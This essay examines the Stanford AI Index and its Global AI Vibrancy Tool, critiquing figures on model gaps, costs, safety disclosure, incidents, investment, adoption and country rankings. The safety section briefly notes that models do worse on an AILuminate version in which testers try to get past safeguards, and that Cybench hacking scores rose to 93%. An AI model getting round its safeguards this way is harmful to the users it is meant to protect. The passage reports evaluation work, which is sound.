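If voters prefer the American model 56 times out of 100, leaving ties aside, its lead is small, and "effectively closed" is a fair description of that result. That description may not fit other abilities. The Index uses ratings that Arena has adjusted for style, but voters may still prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Results from other tests in the 2026 edition are mixed. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, has the top score for answering questions about long credit agreements, but on a test of building complete web applications, the only Chinese model on the chart scores 31%, compared with about 57% for the best American one.

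Maslej told Gradient Flow that the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed from about 8% in January 2024 to 2% in February 2025. The later edition reports that the gap was smallest in August 2024, at 0.5%. If the two sets of ratings are comparable, the gap was already widening by the time he described it as closing.

The gap is easier to interpret in months, counted from when closed models first reached the best open-weight model's current score. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used general benchmark scores to estimate a gap of about three months for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and about six for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Epoch AI had estimated six to seven months for cybersecurity in October, so this measure also depends on the skill being tested. When progress speeds up, a three-month gap represents a larger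 difference in ability than before.

### The falling price of a fixed score

The 2025 edition's best-known figure is a 280-fold fall in the price of using AI. Maslej told Gradient Flow that this applies to models that match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on the MMLU benchmark. Their price fell from about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. He described this period as approximately a year and a half, but the dates are 23 months apart. The price therefore fell about 19-fold per year, rather than the roughly 43-fold per year that 18 months would imply.

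Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, prices would have fallen about 140-fold in 23 months, half the factor in Maslej's example. Prices can also fall much faster than Epoch AI's average in other individual cases. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Because the result depends so much on the test and the score, the average is a better guide than any single example.

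Both calculations hold quality constant, but users often move to better models, which can cost more. A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model needs, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, can use many times more than older ones. Maslej noted that prices had fallen less dramatically for reasoning models. He advised companies to compare the cost of a finished piece of work, such as a software fix, with what a junior developer would charge for it.

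### Which safety results developers publish

To see what developers disclose about safety, Stanford HAI looked for published results for seven well-known models on nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible AI benchmarks. Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible capability results and five of the 63 possible responsible AI results. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, one was for GPT-5.2 and one was for Mistral 3 Large. Developers had published no results on the responsible AI benchmarks for Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Grok 4.1.

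A developer with empty cells may still have done safety testing. The chapter notes that companies run many tests internally but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. The list also mixes benchmarks that measure safeguards, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, with benchmarks that measure dangerous abilities. Cybench, for example, consists of hacking challenges, and the best score on it rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%. The chapter on technical performance counts this as progress by AI agents, but it also means that AI could be more useful to an attacker.

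The 2024 and 2025 editions under Maslej had already noted the gap in reporting, and the 2026 chapter, to which he contributed, gives two reasons for it. The first is that fairness and bias depend on context, so a measure that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for a medical one. The second is that developers choose what to publish. This matters more for tests of whether users can trick a model into giving harmful answers, since those tests apply to almost any chatbot. Maslej also told Gradient Flow that public discussion of AI had moved from safety towards economic opportunity. He did not link this shift to measurement, but it may have reduced the pressure on companies to publish.

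Where comparable safety results exist, they have some of the same problems as capability scores. On HELM Safety, a collection of five tests, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, too close together to distinguish them well. In one version of AILuminate, another safety benchmark, testers try to get around a model's safeguards. Nearly every model did worse in this version, but the published results identify the models only by number, so customers cannot use them to choose a safer one.

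The 2026 edition also claims that improving one aspect of responsible AI tends to make another worse. Its best evidence comes from experiments on face-image classifiers, where a privacy technique reduced accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. Another of its three main studies shows only that different language models score highest on different measures, which doesn't establish that improving one measure harms another. As the chapter notes, the studies cover specific tasks, not general-purpose AI.

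### Why incident counts are not a rate of harm

The Index's count of AI incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, comes from the AI Incident Database. People submit cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and human editors decide which to include. Most of the cases come from English-language media, and the database keeps adding incidents from earlier years. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news reports in several languages, averaged 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, almost as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts are rising, but the gap between them shows that the totals depend heavily on how incidents are collected.

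The 55% rise is good evidence that reports of harm are increasing, but neither count shows whether a typical use of AI has become more or less dangerous. Measuring that would require dividing the harm by the amount of use, which has also grown quickly. More journalists may also be looking for stories of harm. The counts don't reflect severity either; one of Stanford HAI's examples is a whole wave of fake shopping websites with an unknown number of victims.

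The same edition includes a better comparison in its pages on self-driving cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, counted eight injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Human drivers would have had an estimated 198 over the same distance in the same areas. The figures are Waymo's own, but they at least account for the amount of driving. Nobody has a comparable measure of use for chatbots or deepfakes.

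### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Maslej is also a co-author of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and what happens after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest in 2025, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing resources and the effects of their models after release.

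Stanford HAI concludes that AI companies "grew less transparent", but some of the fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were all new in 2025, and their average was about 22. The other nine averaged 49, which is still below the previous year's 58 but halves the decline. The authors had also changed some of the criteria, and several companies from the 2024 list were missing. Measuring how much the companies themselves changed would require scoring the same companies on the same questions in both years.

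## How the Index compares countries and tracks investment, work, law and opinion

The Index's uneven coverage of countries matters most when it compares them, as it does for private investment. By Quid's count, investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones. The United States also had 1,953 newly funded AI companies, more than ten times as many as any other country. Stanford HAI warns that the investment figures probably understate China's total spending, because they leave out the government guidance funds through which the Chinese state invests.

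The missing money could be substantial. China has launched a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund, according to Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025). The fund is almost four times China's private total, though it covers chips in general and will presumably pay out over several years. Even if China spent all of it on AI in one year, American private investment would be nearly five times the fund and China's private investment combined. The American lead is therefore solid, but the 23-to-1 ratio is a poor measure of it. Funding rounds also leave out what established companies in either country spend from their own revenue, for example on data centres.

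### Who uses AI

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) records that the share of organisations using AI in McKinsey's survey rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024. The share reached 88% in the 2026 edition. But Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey which found that a quarter of American businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.

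Both figures can be right, because most American businesses are small, while a consultancy's survey probably reaches mainly larger organisations, where one department's use counts as a yes. The Census figure is a better guide to the typical American business. The 88% is also a poor measure of how much an organisation uses AI, since in nearly every business function fewer than one in ten organisations have deployed AI agents.

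The figures for individual use are harder to reconcile. Stanford HAI writes in a single takeaway that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years and that the United States ranks 24th, at 28.3%. Only 23 countries rank higher, and the highest is at 64%, so the world average can hardly be 53% and the two figures must come from different measures. The American figure matches Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025*, which estimates use among people of working age.

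### Productivity and young developers

Studies of customer support and software development have found productivity gains from AI of 14% to 26%. The effects are weaker or negative in tasks that need more judgement. These studies measure how much people get done on particular tasks, so a whole company's output may not rise by the same amount.

The 2025 edition concluded that AI usually "helps narrow skill gaps across the workforce". A year later, Stanford HAI reported that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers was still growing. Both findings can be true, because a tool that helps beginners most may also let a company hire fewer of them, especially if the company compares the cost of AI with that of a junior developer, as Maslej advised.

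Jobs for older developers grew, so a general slump in software probably doesn't explain the decline in entry-level jobs. But companies that are unsure about the economy often cut junior hiring first, with or without AI. The figures are good evidence that entry-level jobs have shrunk, but weaker evidence that AI is the main cause.

### Papers, patents and researchers

China leads the world in AI papers, citations and patents granted. In 2023 it granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States, but American patents have more impact, and South Korea has the most patents per person. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, supplied the counts of papers and patents for the Index's country ranking. The measure of impact is a necessary correction because a simple count gives minor and important patents the same weight, and some countries grant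 patents more readily than others.

Stanford HAI reports that far fewer AI specialists now move to the United States: the number is 89% lower than in 2017, and it fell by 80% in the last year alone. This implies that the number was still about 55% of its 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the total decline happened in one year. The sudden fall may be real, but it may also partly reflect a delay in the data. LinkedIn and Zeki, another data firm, both supply data to the Index. If the figure relies on people's online profiles, it will miss recent moves until they update them. It also doesn't show that researchers already in the country are leaving.

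### Laws and opinions

The Index team compares legislation by counting the AI-related bills each country has enacted. *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), an early version of the paper on the country ranking, reports that the United States passed 23 such laws from 2017 to 2023 and China passed three. Maslej and his co-authors took the American total as a sign of "a proactive stance in AI regulation".

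The Index's count of AI laws doesn't show how much a country regulates AI. A law that sets up an advisory committee counts as much as one that bans a product, and rules that ministries issue without a parliamentary vote, as often happens in China, don't count at all. In 2025, the first prohibitions of the EU's AI Act took effect, and Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed a national AI law. The United States moved towards deregulation, but its past laws still put it far ahead of China in the cumulative count.

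The Index uses surveys to track public opinion. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public, a 50-point gap. Some of the other 77% of the public may expect little change or have no opinion, rather than expect a negative impact. AI experts aren't necessarily experts on labour markets, and many work in the AI industry. The gap is good evidence that the two groups see AI differently, but it can't show which of them is right. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI, the lowest share among the countries surveyed.

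### How the Global AI Vibrancy Tool turns data into a score

The Global AI Vibrancy Tool combines many of these figures into one score for each of 36 countries. The team once avoided doing this. Swannell's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* includes text, apparently copied from an older version, in which the developers called single rankings "notoriously tricky" and thought it more responsible to let readers choose the settings. The 2024 release still lets users change the weights, but it comes with a default ranking.

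That release has 42 indicators in eight groups, called pillars. The calculation has three steps:

indicator score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

pillar score = weighted average of its indicator scores

total score = weighted average of the pillar scores

In 2023 the United States had the most private AI investment, $67.22 billion, so it scores 100 on that indicator. China had $7.76 billion. If the lowest country's figure is close to zero, China scores about 7.76 ÷ 67.22 × 100, or 11.5. Private investment makes up 15.87% of the economy pillar, so it adds 15.9 points to the US pillar score and 1.8 to China's. The economy pillar makes up 22.86% of the total score, so private investment adds 3.6 points to the US total and 0.4 to China's. That difference of 3.2 points is about a tenth of the 30-point gap between their totals, 70.06 and 40.17.

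The missing Chinese state funds therefore matter less to the ranking than one might expect, because even a perfect score for private investment would leave China almost 27 points behind. The scaling can still mislead, since a country's score depends on the leader's results as well as its own. Chinese private investment rose by 60% between 2023 and 2025, but American investment more than quadrupled, so China would score only 4.3 on this indicator with the 2025 figures.

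If a country has no data for an indicator, the team enters the median of the other countries' values. This helps countries whose true value is below the median and harms those above it. In 2023 the team had data for only 55% of Russia's indicators and 57% of Saudi Arabia's. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* includes both countries because of their strategic importance, with a warning to interpret their results cautiously.

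### Who chose the weights

Four senior members of the Index team each gave every pillar and indicator a weight from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. The weights reflect the quality of the data as well as the importance of the subject. Education, for example, has a low weight because its two indicators cover only degree programmes taught in English.

The early version of the paper has the same 42 indicators and the same data coverage, but different weights:

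| Pillar | Examples of what it measures | Weight in the early version | Weight in the November 2024 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Papers, patents, notable models | 18.2% | 28.6% |
| Responsible AI | Papers at six conferences | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Economy | Investment, hiring, skills | 18.2% | 22.9% |
| Education | Degree programmes in English | 9.1% | 5.7% |
| Diversity | Balance of men and women in AI | 5.5% | 2.9% |
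| Policy and governance | Laws, strategies, mentions in parliament | 12.7% | 11.4% |
| Public opinion | Social media posts about AI | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Infrastructure | Supercomputers, chip exports, internet speed | 14.5% | 17.1% |

A country scores 100 on the national AI strategy indicator if it has a strategy and 0 if it does not. Under the tool's weights, publishing a strategy adds 4.4 points to a country's total, as long as at least one other country has none. That is more than the United States gets for leading the world in private investment. The tool also counts every new law as a sign of vibrancy, whether or not the law helps anyone.

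The public opinion pillar uses people's posts about AI rather than opinion surveys, because the authors found that surveys often skip years and change their questions. About 61% of the pillar measures how much people in a country post about AI, and the rest measures whether the posts are positive. Quid, one of the Index's supporters, supplies all of this pillar and two-thirds of the economy pillar, so data from this one company make up about a fifth of the total score.

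The country comparison omits business adoption because the available surveys cover too few countries. Including it might change the results considerably, given that the United States ranks only 24th for individual use.

### How stable the ranking is

The change of weights in 2024 shows how much the ranking depends on them, since the data appear to be the same in both versions. The United States, China and Britain stayed in the top three places. India and the United Arab Emirates swapped fourth and fifth, and Japan replaced Belgium in the top ten. The gaps between countries changed more than their order. China's lead over Britain grew from 4.5 points in the early version to 13 in the published one.

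Population matters even more. When the ranking is calculated per person, Luxembourg comes first, followed by Singapore and the United States. The standard ranking is supposed to use absolute numbers, but several of its indicators are rates, such as the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills. This helps explain why Luxembourg, with fewer than a million people, comes third in the economic sub-ranking, less than a point behind China.

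Maslej and his co-authors acknowledge much of this. They write that the ranking depends heavily on the weights, that small changes in them can reorder the middle and lower ranks, and that an unusual value can move a country for a single year. Only nine points separate Britain in third place from Singapore in tenth. They advise interpreting ranks below the top few flexibly. These warnings are sensible but hard to fit in a headline about a country's rank. They also planned to add averages over three or five years.

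### What the tool can say about the United States and China

At the 2024 release, Maslej said that stories about which countries lead in AI had become "more prominent than ever", and that the team wanted to ground them in fact. Stanford HAI's launch article, *Global AI Power Rankings*, said that the United States "is quickly pulling away" from China. Within months, DeepSeek had briefly matched the best American model, and the 2026 edition describes the performance gap as effectively closed.

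The Index's country-ranking tool counts how many notable models a country builds, but none of its 42 indicators measures how good the best one is. A country's best models can therefore catch up with the leader's while the country falls further behind in the ranking. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025) reports that the United States scored 78.60 and China 36.95 in the 2025 release, a gap of almost 42 points. Maslej argued that data on the efficiency of algorithms might have made DeepSeek's success less surprising, but the country ranking would not have.

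### India's rise to third place

The 2025 release, which covers data up to 2024, put India third. Daily Excelsior, using a report from the news agency PTI, wrote that the country had climbed four places from seventh. Yet the previous release had ranked India fourth for 2023, the same year for which the new one put it seventh:

| Country | 2023 data, 2024 release | 2023 data, 2025 release | 2024 data, 2025 release |
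|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4th | 7th | 3rd |
| United Kingdom | 3rd | 6th | 5th |

The first two columns must differ because of a new method or revised data, not because of anything that happened in India or Britain after 2023. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, mention "a streamlined indicator set". AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that the number of scored indicators fell from 42 to 23, and that education, diversity and workforce data went into a new talent pillar, making seven pillars in total.

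The figure of 23 indicators is uncertain. The AI Spectrum India article dates the data to 2025, a year too late, and an older page for *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* also lists 23 indicators, for 29 countries. PTI independently reports seven pillars, including talent, so that part of the description is probably correct. In June 2026, Stanford HAI's page for the tool, *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, still described 42 indicators, eight pillars and data up to 2023.

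If the team applied the new method to both years, India's rise from seventh to third reflects changes in the underlying data rather than the method. The size of the rise still depends on the method, because India rose only one place between the two releases. Britain fell from third to fifth between the releases, but rose from sixth to fifth under the newer method.

India's score was 21.59, about five points above Britain's and 15 below China's. So India was much closer to fifth place than to second.

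In Lokmat Times' *India jumps to No. 3 on Global AI Vibrancy Index* (2025), Priyank Kharge, the technology minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, used the ranking to promote the state's own spending, including a fund of 6 billion rupees for new technology companies. The article attributes India's rise partly to progress in policy, although PTI reported that India had dropped five places on policy and governance. A brief from PIB, the Indian government's press office, cites the top-three rank as evidence of the country's AI capability.

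The ranking also came up at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, after the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) placed India in a second group of AI economies. The federal minister Ashwini Vaishnaw replied that Stanford ranked India third in "AI penetration, AI preparedness and AI talent", according to Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung*. The third place was for the overall score, and Kharge had put India second for talent. The IMF publishes a separate index of preparedness.
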